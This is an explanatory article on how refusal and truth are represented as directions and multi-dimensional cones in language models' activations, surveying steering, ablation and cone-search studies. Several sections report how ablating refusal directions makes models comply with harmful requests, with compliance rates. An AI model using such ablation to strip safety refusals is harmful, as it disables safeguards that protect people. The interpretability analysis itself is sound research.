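# Many internal directions for one behavior: concept cones, orthogonal steering vectors and what they say about how a model represents a trait

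## What does it mean for a direction inside a model to control a behavior?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its internal numbers while it runs, leaving the trained weights unchanged. A researcher adds one fixed vector to the numbers that pass from layer to layer. Depending on the vector, the model may then refuse harmless requests or write code when nobody asked for any. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) classes steering, along with fine-tuning and prompting, as a way of adapting a model, and describes it as easy to undo.

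Researchers also treat steering as evidence about how a model works. If adding a vector makes a model refuse, they often describe the vector as the model's own representation of refusal. Several groups have since found many different vectors, some at right angles to one another, that have the same effect in the same model. How much this matters depends on what the tests of a direction measure.

### The residual stream

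Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer two components act on a token's vector x: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network, the MLP, which works on each token separately. Neither component replaces x. Leaving aside some normalization steps, the layer computes

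x̃ = x + Attention(x and the vectors before it)

x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

so a running sum travels from the bottom of the model to the top, where the model converts it into probabilities for the next token. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, an idea that goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Its value at one layer and one token is an activation.

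Because layers add to the residual stream, a later layer can use what any earlier layer put there. In the two language models that *Talking Heads* examines, layers write features into small subspaces of the stream and later layers read them out. This also makes steering possible, because a vector that a researcher adds reaches later layers in the same form as one that an earlier layer added.

An activation with d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a vector r of length 1. The component of an activation x along r is the number rᵀx, which we get by multiplying r and x entry by entry and summing the results.

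### Adding a direction and removing it

Steering replaces an activation x with x + αr, where r is the direction and α sets how far to push. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues described an early version in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023). They ran a model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracted one prompt's activations from the other's. They then multiplied the difference by a coefficient and added it to the model's activations at one layer while the model generated text. Steering worked best at the middle layers.

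Ablation replaces x with x − r rᵀx. The subtracted term is the part of x that lies along r, so the result has no component in that direction and is otherwise unchanged.

Adding a direction and ablating it test different things. Consider a model with only three numbers in its residual stream, where harmful requests produce the activation (2, 2, 1) and harmless ones produce (0, 0, 1). Suppose the later layers produce a refusal exactly when the first two numbers sum to more than 1. Adding 2 along the first axis turns the harmless activation into (2, 0, 1), and the model refuses, so the first axis is sufficient for refusal. Ablating the first axis from the harmful activation leaves (0, 2, 1). The first two numbers now sum to 2, which is still above the threshold, so the model still refuses and the first axis isn't necessary.

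If refusal instead requires both of the first two numbers to exceed 1, each intervention still produces the same activations as before. But adding along the first axis no longer produces a refusal, and ablating that axis now prevents one.

| Rule in the later layers | Direction | Added to the harmless activation | Ablated from the harmful activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum above 1 | First axis | (2, 0, 1): refuses | (0, 2, 1): refuses |
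| Sum above 1 | Second axis | (0, 2, 1): refuses | (2, 0, 1): refuses |
| Sum above 1 | Diagonal between them | (2, 2, 1): refuses | (0, 0, 1): answers |
| Both above 1 | First axis | (2, 0, 1): answers | (0, 2, 1): answers |
| Both above 1 | Diagonal between them | (2, 2, 1): refuses | (0, 0, 1): answers |

The diagonal, (1, 1, 0) scaled to length 1, passes both tests under either rule. So we can show that a direction is both sufficient and necessary in this sense and still not know what the later layers compute from it.

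In real models, addition and ablation differ in further ways. Adding r can move an activation outside the range that ordinary prompts produce, and adding too much degrades the text. Ablating r sets the activation's component along r to zero, which does nothing if ordinary activations have no such component. Zero may differ from the component's usual value on harmless prompts. Researchers also commonly ablate r at every layer but add it at only one.

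### Two ways of finding a direction

The simpler method needs two sets of prompts that differ in the trait of interest. A researcher records the activations at one layer and token position, averages them within each set and subtracts:

v = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

Scaled to length 1, v is the difference-in-means direction. In the three-number model, it is the diagonal, and the third number drops out because it is the same in both sets. Subtracting the means cancels whatever the sets share but keeps everything that differs on average, including unwanted differences. If the harmful requests in the sample happen to be shorter, part of the vector will reflect length. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes this as contamination by other factors that co-occur with the target concept in the data.

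The other method searches for a vector that produces the desired output. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) start with a random vector, run the model with that vector added or ablated, and measure how far the output is from what they want. They then use gradient descent, the procedure that also trains the model, to adjust the vector repeatedly and reduce this error, while the model's weights stay frozen. The error has three parts, which measure whether adding the vector makes the model refuse harmless requests, whether ablating it stops the model from refusing harmful ones, and whether ablating it leaves the answers to harmless requests unchanged.

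A difference in means measures how activations differ between two sets of prompts, and only an intervention can show whether the model uses that difference. An optimized direction is selected because it controls the output, but the model may not use it when nobody intervenes. The ablation term in Wollschläger and colleagues' search partly addresses this, because ablating a direction has no effect if ordinary activations have no component along it. A search that used only addition could select such a direction.

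### How close are two directions?

The usual measure of how closely two vectors u and v align is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. It equals uᵀv divided by the product of their lengths, so it depends only on their directions. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are orthogonal (at right angles) and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to orthogonal, so intuitions from two or three dimensions are misleading. If we rotate the coordinate axes so that the first axis lies along one direction, the cosine between the two directions is the first coordinate of the other direction's unit vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates sum to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d. Each coordinate is also equally likely to be positive or negative, so the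 cosine has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d. The standard deviation is 0.58 in three dimensions, where almost any angle is unremarkable, and 0.014 when d = 5,120.

A cosine of 0.27 in such a model is about nineteen standard deviations from zero, so chance doesn't explain it. The overlap is still small, since the angle is 74 degrees and only about 7% of one vector's squared length lies along the other. Both facts matter when two directions are described as "nearly orthogonal" or "related". The standard deviation calculation assumes that directions are spread evenly over the space, but activations in real models vary much more along some directions than others, so two vectors from the same model may overlap for reasons unrelated to the behavior. Cosines between vectors for unrelated behaviors are a better baseline, where a study has them.

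A cosine near zero is also weak evidence. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, recount how one line of work took orthogonality between certain concepts as a sign of meaningful structure, until others pointed out that random concepts are nearly orthogonal too. More fundamentally, angles depend on a choice of geometry, as Yao, Li and Liu (2026) stress in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, but multiplying the first coordinate by ten turns them into (10, 1) and (10, −1), which have a cosine of 0.98. Orthogonality describes activations in the coordinates the model happens to use and doesn't show whether later layers treat the two directions differently.

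### The linear representation hypothesis

Treating a direction as a representation rests on an idea from earlier work on word vectors. In 2013, researchers noticed that "king" minus "queen" came out close to "man" minus "woman", as if gender were a fixed offset in the space. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues popularized the modern version of the idea, that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues counted 5 papers that used its name, "linear representation hypothesis", by the end of 2022, and 612 by December 2025.

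The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis says that all features are linear directions. This has clear counterexamples, since some language models represent the days of the week on a circle, which takes two dimensions. The weak form says only that some features are linear directions. Lee and colleagues object that almost nothing could refute the weak form, because a defender can always say that a counterexample isn't one of the linear features. They want each claim to name the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data. They also want researchers to distinguish two claims that the literature tends to conflate: that a feature can be read linearly from the activations, and that the model uses that representation to produce its output.

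Neither form limits a feature to one direction. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* states this explicitly and cites superposition, in which a model stores many features in overlapping subspaces.

### A single direction for refusal

The best-known evidence that a direction can control a behavior comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). They studied 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed difference-in-means vectors between harmful and harmless requests at many layers and token positions, tested them on held-out prompts and kept one. Adding this vector made the models refuse harmless requests, and ablating its direction largely stopped them from refusing harmful ones. Arditi and colleagues concluded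 that a one-dimensional subspace mediates refusal, and described the direction as necessary and sufficient.

That was a striking result, especially across so many models. But "single" in the title could mean either that one direction is enough to switch refusal on or off, or that only one direction can do it. The experiments show only the first. The selection step picked the best direction from a list of candidates, which doesn't establish how many others would also have worked.

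The direction also seems to affect behavior other than refusal. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated difference-in-means directions in seven models, every model's score fell on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The smallest Gemma 2 model's score fell from 55.8 to 47.8.

Yao and colleagues raise a more formal objection. Addition depends on the vector's length as well as its direction, while ablation depends only on the line it lies on. The two tests therefore concern different mathematical objects, and the joint conclusion about a "single refusal direction" is stronger than either test supports. This objection seems right but fairly mild, since any nonzero vector determines a line and both experimental results still stand. However, the tests can't by themselves show that there is one internal quantity whose presence causes refusal and whose absence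 prevents it.

Arditi and colleagues presented their work as an existence proof. They named the vector the "refusal direction" for what it does, and said that its meaning remained unclear. It might represent harm or danger, for example, with the model refusing as a result.

### From control to representation

The claim that a direction controls a behavior describes what happens when someone intervenes on that direction. Inferring that the direction is "the model's representation of the behavior" goes further, because this is a claim about how the model works without intervention, and "the" implies that there is only one such direction.

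Successful steering supports the second statement less than it might appear to. Ostermann and colleagues, who are enthusiastic about steering, argue that it needs only places in the model where adding a vector has a predictable effect, not perfect linearity. If they are right, successful steering is strong evidence only that such places exist.

The label researchers give a direction is also a guess. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on the board game Othello. Researchers who looked for a linear representation of black and white stones reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. Looking for "my stone" and "your stone" instead raised accuracy to 99%. The model did represent the board linearly, but in terms the first researchers hadn't thought to try.

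Early evidence also suggested that several vectors can control the same behavior. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) used seven types of prompt to build steering vectors for the same behaviors in Llama 2 7B Chat. The vectors pointed in distinct directions and worked about equally well. Wollschläger and colleagues report orthogonal directions for refusal, and even whole cones of directions that all control it. Braun's vectors could share a single underlying direction and differ only because of the prompt formats, but orthogonal directions are harder to explain that way.

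If a second direction had the same effect, adding the first would still cause refusal and ablating it would still remove refusal. But if both directions pass these tests, passing them can't be what makes one of them the representation of refusal. A researcher who had found the second direction first would have called it the refusal direction. This is also a practical problem for anyone who monitors a model along one direction, because they are assuming the behavior will show up there. A model can have two such directions but only one mechanism for refusing. In the three-number model with the sum rule, for example, the first and second axes are orthogonal and each can cause refusal alone, but the later layers compute only one sum.

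## How many directions control refusal, and are they independent?

Averaging activations can make refusal appear to have only one direction. Wollschläger and colleagues applied Arditi and colleagues' selection procedure to Qwen 2.5 7B and tried difference-in-means candidates from many layers and token positions, but only one could induce refusal without large side effects. Using a gradient search, they found families of refusal directions in the same model.

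### What the search rewards

Wollschläger and colleagues require two properties of a refusal direction r. The first is monotonic scaling, which means that adding more of r to the activations should keep raising the probability of refusal. The second is surgical ablation, which means that removing the component along r should make the model answer harmful requests it used to refuse, without changing its behavior on harmless ones.

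The search measures these properties with a three-part error. The addition and ablation terms are low when the model gives a high probability to the desired text, which is a refusal when r is added and an answer when r is ablated. The retain term measures side effects on harmless requests using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is larger the more two probability distributions differ. The addition term uses one fixed strength, so it doesn't directly reward a steady rise in refusal as the strength increases. The researchers checked for that rise afterwards in Gemma 2 2B by varying the strength.

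The search also needs target texts, which are examples of the refusals and answers that a direction should make likely. The researchers generated these with the same model while adding or ablating its difference-in-means direction. Every direction the search finds therefore reproduces the effects of that original direction.

Ablating a single optimized direction suppressed refusal about as well as ablating the difference-in-means direction. A judge model scored, from 0 to 100, how far each model complied with a standard set of harmful requests. After ablation, the seven models scored between 53 and 80 with either kind of direction. Ablating the optimized directions had smaller side effects. In Gemma 2 2B, it lowered the TruthfulQA score by 4.4 points, a little over half the drop from ablating the difference-in-means direction.

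In Llama 3 8B, the compliance score after ablation was above 80 for a wide range of weights on the addition and ablation terms, as long as both terms were used. With only the addition term it was about 20, so a search by addition alone can select a direction that the model hardly depends on.

### From one direction to a cone

To look for more than one direction, Wollschläger and colleagues optimized N orthogonal unit vectors b₁, …, b_N together. These are the basis of a concept cone, the set

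{λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0}

without the zero vector. In two dimensions it is a quarter of a plane, and in three it is one corner of a room, extended outward forever. For the set to count as a refusal cone, every direction in it must have both refusal properties.

The coefficients can't be negative because the effect of adding a direction depends on its sign. If adding b₁ pushes the model toward refusal, adding −b₁ pushes it away, and adding a mixture such as b₁ − b₂ may do nothing. Ablation has no such restriction because r and −r lie on the same line, so ablating either has the same effect.

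At each step of the search, the researchers drew unit vectors uniformly from the whole cone and computed the three-part error on them. They sampled the whole cone because later layers are nonlinear, so two directions could each control refusal while some mixture of them fails. They also computed the error on the basis vectors, which lie on the edges of the cone and tend to fail first. After each update, they made the basis orthogonal again.

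Wollschläger et al. (2025) found refusal cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. To measure a cone, they drew 256 directions from it and ablated each one separately. The least effective of these directions removed refusal less well as the number of dimensions grew, and in Gemma 2 2B the drop was pronounced at five. Inducing refusal was easier than removing it. In the Qwen 2.5 models, most directions still induced refusal when added, even in the larger cones.

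The result of "up to five dimensions" is weaker than it sounds. When no candidate basis had N vectors that all worked, the researchers kept the one whose sampled directions did best, so a reported cone can include basis vectors that fail. The sampled directions are also less varied than the dimension suggests. For uniform samples from a five-dimensional cone, the average cosine is 0.70 between two directions and 0.84 between a direction and the cone's central axis. A high typical score is therefore mainly evidence that directions near the middle work. The low end of the scores is better evidence about whether there are five distinct directions.

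Within the Qwen 2.5 family, performance fell more slowly in larger models as the cone's dimension increased. Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that a wider residual stream leaves more room for distinct directions. The residual stream has 5,120 dimensions in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. But 1,536 dimensions already have room for 1,536 orthogonal vectors, so width alone can't be what limits a model to three or four. Larger models would also have to compute refusal differently.

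The researchers also tested whether the directions complement one another. In Gemma 2 2B, they sampled several directions from a four-dimensional cone and kept the most effective one for each prompt. For comparison, they randomly sampled the same number of responses under a single optimized direction and again kept the best. Using several directions worked better when the number of samples was small, but the advantage faded with more samples because the randomness of the responses mattered more. This is some evidence that different directions work best for different prompts, though the effect is modest.

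### Orthogonal directions can still interact

Ablating v from an activation x leaves the component along an orthogonal direction r exactly as it was:

rᵀ(x − v vᵀx) = rᵀx − (rᵀv)(vᵀx) = rᵀx, because rᵀv = 0.

This holds only at the point of the ablation. The next attention or MLP component receives a changed activation, so it may add a different amount of r to the residual stream.

Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether orthogonal refusal directions are independent. They found a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference-in-means direction, ran 128 harmful requests through Gemma 2 2B, and recorded the cosine between the activation and each direction at every layer. Ablating either direction made the activations align less with the other in later layers. They saw similar interactions in other models. Ablating an orthogonal direction can therefore reduce refusal partly by weakening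 the difference-in-means direction.

They proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Write x⁽ˡ⁾ for the activation at layer l in a normal run, and x⁽ˡ⁾₋ᵥ for the activation at the same layer when v is ablated there and at every earlier layer. Two directions u and v are representationally independent if, at every layer l in the set under study,

cos(x⁽ˡ⁾, u) = cos(x⁽ˡ⁾₋ᵥ, u) and cos(x⁽ˡ⁾, v) = cos(x⁽ˡ⁾₋ᵤ, v).

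The condition means that ablating either direction doesn't change how strongly the model expresses the other. It nearly implies orthogonality, because the middle expression in the earlier equation equals rᵀx only if rᵀv is zero or the activation has no component along v. It also rules out indirect effects through later layers, which can occur even when the directions are orthogonal.

The search can only approximate this. The researchers added a fourth term to the error that penalizes the squared difference between the two sides of each equation, averaged over layers. They applied it only to the first 90% of the layers, because applying it closer to the output constrained the model's answers too much. Their results therefore don't show independence in the last few layers, where different influences on the same output have to combine.

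Wollschläger and colleagues still found refusal directions when they required each new one to be independent of the difference-in-means direction and of all those found before it. Ablating these directions had clearly more effect than ablating random vectors, but much less than ablating the difference-in-means direction. Ablating the first brought the compliance rate to around 36%, and later ones generally had less effect. They suggest that the effect declines either because each extra constraint makes the search harder or because the model has only a limited number of such directions.

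They then ablated several independent directions at once in Gemma 2 2B. Compliance rose with each added direction. With four, it exceeded the level reached by ablating the difference-in-means direction, and adding more raised it only slightly. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not produce a similar increase. They also found that input text alone, without any editing of activations, can reduce how strongly a model expresses the first independent direction.

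From these results they conclude that "multiple *independent* mechanisms" mediate refusal. The condition they imposed is narrower than this conclusion, because it concerns only how strongly a model expresses two directions, not what later layers do with them. Two such directions could still contribute to a single sum, as in the earlier three-number model.

### Could one readout explain the results?

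Suppose that later layers decide whether to refuse by looking at the activation's component along a single readout direction w. Any N orthogonal directions can share w equally. If

w = (b₁ + b₂ + … + b_N)/√N

then each bᵢ has a cosine of 1/√N with w, which is 0.71 for two directions and 0.45 for five. Adding any of the five pushes the activation along w by 45% of what adding w itself would do. With enough strength, each would cause refusal.

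This account also predicts the shape of the cone. A unit vector with coefficients s₁, …, s_N has a cosine of (s₁ + … + s_N)/√N with w. If no coefficient is negative, the coefficients sum to at least 1 because their squares sum to 1. Every direction in the cone therefore has a cosine of at least 1/√N with the readout. Only the basis vectors reach this minimum, which falls as N grows. If the signs are mixed, the cosine can be zero, as it is for b₁ − b₂. A single readout would therefore produce a cone in which every direction works when added, but the basis vectors at its edges have the weakest effect, and that effect is weaker in larger cones.

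Ablation is harder to explain this way. Suppose the part of the activation that drives refusal lies along w and has length c. Its component along b₁ is c/√N, and removing that component lowers the readout by c/√N × 1/√N = c/N. With five directions, ablating one removes a fifth of the signal. That would stop refusal only if the readout for most harmful requests was barely above the threshold.

Two separate on-off mechanisms also can't both pass the addition and ablation tests on the same requests. Suppose harmful requests turn on two mechanisms, A and B, and harmless requests leave both off. If B passes the addition test, turning on B alone in a harmless request makes the model refuse. If A passes the ablation test, turning off A in a harmful request makes the model answer. In both cases A is off and B is on, so the model would have to refuse and answer in the same state. Two mechanisms could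 still explain the results if steering pushes B far above its ordinary level, or if different requests depend on different mechanisms. The second possibility would be real independence and would fit the partial success of the first independent direction.

A single readout can also pass the ablation test if later layers amplify small changes. If ablating one direction lowers the readout slightly, and later layers then write less of the refusal signal, the total drop may be much more than a fifth. The interaction between orthogonal directions looks like an example of this. Amplification doesn't explain the representationally independent directions, because the search selected them for not changing one another's expression in later layers.

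For those there is another possibility, because ablation also removes whatever part of a component harmful and harmless prompts share. Consider a model with three numbers in its residual stream that refuses when their sum is above 2:

| Intervention | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 3, −3), sum 3: refuses | (1, 3, −3), sum 1: answers |
| Add 2 along the first axis | (5, 3, −3), sum 5: refuses | (3, 3, −3), sum 3: refuses |
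| Add 2 along the second axis | (3, 5, −3), sum 5: refuses | (1, 5, −3), sum 3: refuses |
| Ablate the first axis | (0, 3, −3), sum 0: answers | (0, 3, −3), sum 0: answers |
| Ablate the second axis | (3, 0, −3), sum 0: answers | (1, 0, −3), sum −2: answers |
| Ablate both | (0, 0, −3), sum −3: answers | (0, 0, −3), sum −3: answers |

The first two axes are orthogonal, and ablating either leaves the component along the other unchanged. Adding either induces refusal, and ablating either stops refusal without changing the response to harmless requests. Yet the model computes only one sum, and the second axis doesn't distinguish harmful from harmless requests, since its value is 3 for both. Ablating it stops refusal because the model's threshold is set for a sum that includes this constant 3.

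The same thing may be happening in real models. A refusal direction orthogonal to the difference-in-means vector has the same average component on harmful and harmless prompts at the layer and token position where the researchers computed that vector. Wollschläger and colleagues ablate directions at every layer and token, so the effect on refusal could still come from information about harmfulness that the direction carries elsewhere. But ablation might instead remove a constant that the refusal decision depends on, in which case the direction wouldn't track whether a request is harmful.

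The gain from joint ablation doesn't show whether the directions are independent either. If several orthogonal directions each overlap with the same readout, ablating more of them removes more of the signal, so compliance should rise steadily and then level off. The difference-in-means vectors from different layers probably point in similar directions, so ablating a second one would remove little beyond what the first already removed.

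The shared-overlap explanation makes one testable prediction. The squared cosines between a readout and any set of orthogonal directions sum to at most 1, so hundreds of such directions can't all overlap strongly with the readout. In the simple case where the refusal signal lies along the readout, each squared cosine is also the share of the signal that ablating that direction removes. Four directions orthogonal to the difference in means can then together remove more of the signal than it does only if its cosine with the readout is below 0.71, so that ablating it removes less than half. If that cosine turned out to be 0.9 in Gemma 2 2B, this simple version of the single-readout account would be wrong.

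Directions that are related by construction also suppress refusal more when ablated together. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) uses a self-organizing map, which spreads a grid of points over the activations of harmful prompts. Each direction runs between one of these points and the center of the harmless activations. Ablating several of these directions suppressed refusal more than ablating the single direction between the centers of the harmful and harmless activations. As more directions were ablated, the cluster of harmful activations shrank and moved toward the harmless ones. Ablating several directions can therefore work better because it removes more of one spread-out difference between the two sets of prompts.

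Wollschläger and colleagues optimized all of their directions on the same targets, which they acknowledge may keep the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms. Those targets came from steering with the difference-in-means direction, so the search would be unlikely to find a mechanism that produces a different style of refusal. Some refusals plausibly do use different directions, because *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct difference-in-means directions for different categories of refusal.

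The experiments show that several orthogonal directions can control refusal in one model, and that some of them barely affect one another's expression. They don't establish that the model has several refusal mechanisms, because the same measurements also fit a model with one readout, some amplification and some constants that it relies on.

### The cone search on newer models

Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, repeated the cone search on Qwen 2.5 7B and three Qwen3 models. The Qwen3 models can reason at length before answering. Winninger turned this reasoning off during the search because, with it on, they begin with the same word whether or not they are about to refuse.

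Winninger also tried a method that needs much less compute, based on the recursive feature machine. It involves training a classifier to tell harmful from harmless prompts by their activations, then extracting the directions along which the classifier's output changes fastest, without testing whether those directions affect what the model writes. For both methods, Winninger ablated the first direction alone, the first three together and the first five together, and used judge models to measure how often the model then complied with harmful requests.

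| Model | Difference in means | Cone search, 1 direction | Cone search, 5 directions | Classifier method, 1 direction | Classifier method, 5 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65% | 67% | 72% | 77% | 96% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 80% | 76% | 79% | 73% | 94% |
| Qwen3 4B | 51% | 52% | 56% | 52% | 92% |
| Qwen3 8B | 7% | 23% | 34% | 20% | 73% |
| Qwen3 14B | 6% | not run | not run | 6% | 19% |

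In three of the four models, going from one direction to five in the cone search added only 3 to 5 points. That is close to the margin of error, and the two judges disagreed on 16% of cases. If refusal depends on a single readout, the gain should be small, because the best single direction would already be close to that readout and a five-dimensional cone containing the readout would have nothing more to remove. Separate mechanisms should have produced a larger gain. Qwen3 8B is the exception, with a gain of 11 points.

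The classifier method gave different results. In Qwen3 8B, ablating its first direction alone had little effect, while ablating five together had a large one. Ablating random directions had no effect in that model, so the larger effect isn't just from damaging the model. But when Winninger added the directions one at a time to activations on harmless requests, only the first clearly induced refusal. The second did so for some requests before the text became garbled, the third and fourth did almost nothing, and the fifth did nothing. By the two properties that define a refusal cone, most of these directions aren't refusal directions. They may carry information about harmfulness that the refusal decision uses, so that removing them all keeps the model from recognizing a request as harmful. Winninger leaves open whether the difference between ablating and adding the directions reflects the model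 or a mistake in the implementation.

Winninger takes the pattern across model sizes as a sign that larger models encode refusal in more dimensions, in agreement with the earlier cone results. This is hard to assess because, in the 14-billion-parameter model, five directions from the classifier method raised compliance to only 19%. That could mean that refusal occupies many more dimensions in that model, or that the method doesn't find the right ones.

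The first direction usually matters most, however many there are. In Winninger's experiments, leaving it out greatly weakened the joint ablation. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) similarly reports that one direction summarizes refusals of harmful requests well (73.5 to 79.7%) in three models from different families.

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, studied steering vectors for traits such as power-seeking, which can weaken refusal as a side effect. In Qwen 2.5 7B, steering raised the average rate of unsafe answers from 24.5% to 35.0%. Removing the difference-in-means refusal direction from the steering vector lowered the rate only to 33.6%. Removing one learned direction lowered it to 15.7%, but this isn't evidence that refusal has a single dimension.

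The failure of the standard direction is consistent with the finding that other directions also affect refusal. But the success of one learned direction isn't evidence of how many there are, because one would have been enough however many dimensions refusal occupied. Projecting a subspace of any size out of one fixed vector subtracts a single vector from it, and ablating only the direction of the subtracted vector gives the same result.

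### How refusal training changes the geometry

The number of dimensions may depend more on the examples that taught a model to refuse than on refusal as a concept. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, bases this argument on how a model learns the first word of a refusal. When a model trains on a harmful request paired with a refusal, the loss on the first word pushes the final activation toward that word's output vector and away from those of the words the model currently predicts. If almost every refusal in the training data opens with "I", the push is nearly the same each time, so the changes accumulate along one direction.

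Labunets measures this with the stable rank of a matrix, which is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest of them. Applied to a set of vectors, it is 1 when they all lie along one line and 5 when they are spread evenly over five perpendicular directions. For the list of first words in a set of refusals, it has a simple form:

stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals that open with the most common word)

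If half of all refusals open with the same word, the stable rank is 2, however varied the other half is.

Labunets tested one small model, OLMo 2 1B. He subtracted the average activation on harmless prompts from the activation on each harmful prompt, and found that the resulting vectors had stable ranks of about 1 to 3. Sets of 80 prompts whose refusals opened with more varied words had higher stable ranks, and ablating a single difference-in-means direction had less effect on those prompts. However, prompts that draw different refusals may also differ in topic, which weakens the comparison.

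In a second experiment, Labunets kept the prompts fixed and fine-tuned copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. The training refusals for each copy used 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different opening words, and the copies were compared when each first refused at least 60% of the questions. More varied openings again raised the stable rank and made ablating a single direction less effective. This is decent evidence that training data can change how concentrated refusal is, at least in a small model.

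Stable rank is weaker evidence about the number of refusal directions. It measures how activations spread, and Labunets notes that it doesn't measure causal influence or intrinsic dimension. Activations can vary along a direction that has no effect on refusal. Labunets also didn't test ablating several directions at once, so the varied refusals may depend on two or three directions, while the uniform ones depended on one.

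The refusal direction also depends on how a model is trained to refuse. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three ways of teaching the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B to refuse: plain example answers, examples with written reasoning about whether the request was safe, and pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In all three models, the difference-in-means direction moved away from the base model's and differed between methods. The directions from plain examples and preference pairs were closer to each other than either was to the direction from reasoning examples.

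In Llama and Qwen, training on the reasoning examples also produced a refusal signal that grew gradually through the network, while the other two methods produced one that peaked in particular layers. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the preference method needed a different set of prompts. Nguyen and colleagues measured only one direction per layer, so their results show that training changes where refusal lies but can't show how many dimensions it has.

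Labunets found that the refusal direction was more stable within a single training history. Among the released versions of OLMo 2 1B, the base model had no detectable working refusal direction. One was present after the first round of fine-tuning on example answers, and later rounds hardly changed it. If this holds more widely, the early refusal examples largely determine the geometry of refusal, and models with different early examples could differ in both the direction and the number of dimensions that a search finds.

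### Cones for truth

Refusal is unusual because developers train it deliberately, often with stock phrases. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) applied the same search to truth in *From Directions to Cones*. They gave models simple statements about cities, chemical elements and animals, and allowed only "Yes" or "No" answers. Adding a truth direction had to change the answer to a false statement from "No" to "Yes", and ablating it had to change the answer to a true statement from "Yes" to "No", with little effect on ordinary instructions. They then drew 64 random directions from each cone and measured how often an intervention switched a correct answer to a wrong one.

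| Model | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 91.2% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 98.6% | 45.1% | 67.2% | 78.9% | 65.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 97.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100% | 100% | 53.7% | 43.1% | 27.1% |

The larger models again support more dimensions, which suggests that cones aren't unique to refusal. But these figures are averages over sampled directions, and the samples cluster around the middle of the cone, so a rate of 100% in five dimensions doesn't show that each of the five basis vectors works on its own.

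It is also doubtful that the cones represent truth. A direction that made the model more inclined to say "Yes" would pass both tests. Yu and colleagues found that the choice of answer words made little difference, and that models sometimes answered with "Sí" or "Nein" when free to use any word. These results rule out a direction tied to one English token, but not a general tendency to affirm. A test could distinguish a truth direction from an affirming one by using statements for which the truthful answer is "No" and requiring a truth direction to produce that "No".

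Yu and colleagues also compared each basis vector with the difference-in-means direction for truth. In Gemma 2 9B, the first vector's cosine with that direction was between 0.12 and 0.23, depending on the size of the cone, and the others had cosines of around 10⁻⁹. They take this to confirm that the difference in means captures only one facet of truth. But two unrelated directions in a model of that width would typically have a cosine of about 0.02, which is millions of times larger. Values this close to zero almost certainly come from how the procedure constructs the basis, so they aren't evidence about how the model represents truth.

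Yu and colleagues also looked for a sentiment cone, using a set of movie reviews, but found no meaningful one. They never properly searched for a toxicity cone, because no single direction worked well enough to generate the target texts. As they used it, the method can look for further directions only where researchers already have one that works.

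## Do different reasons for refusing have different directions?

Models decline requests for many reasons. A request may be dangerous, need knowledge the model lacks, or be too vague to answer. The cone searches on refusal didn't compare these cases, because they used only harmful and harmless requests. If directions do differ by reason, this could be non-uniqueness, where a single behavior has several directions. It could instead be that "refusal" is one label for several behaviors, each with its own direction.

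### Directions for eleven kinds of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues) uses eleven sets of prompts drawn from four public datasets. Six concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech, crime and unqualified professional advice. Two concern the model's limits, including requests that treat it as human, and two concern incomplete or indeterminate requests. The last set contrasts the unsafe prompts in the XSTest dataset with harmless prompts that resemble them, so it is another safety set, although the paper labels it "over-refusal", meaning refusal of harmless requests. For each set, the paper computes a difference-in-means direction from 32 prompts that call for refusal and 32 benign ones, in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B Chat.

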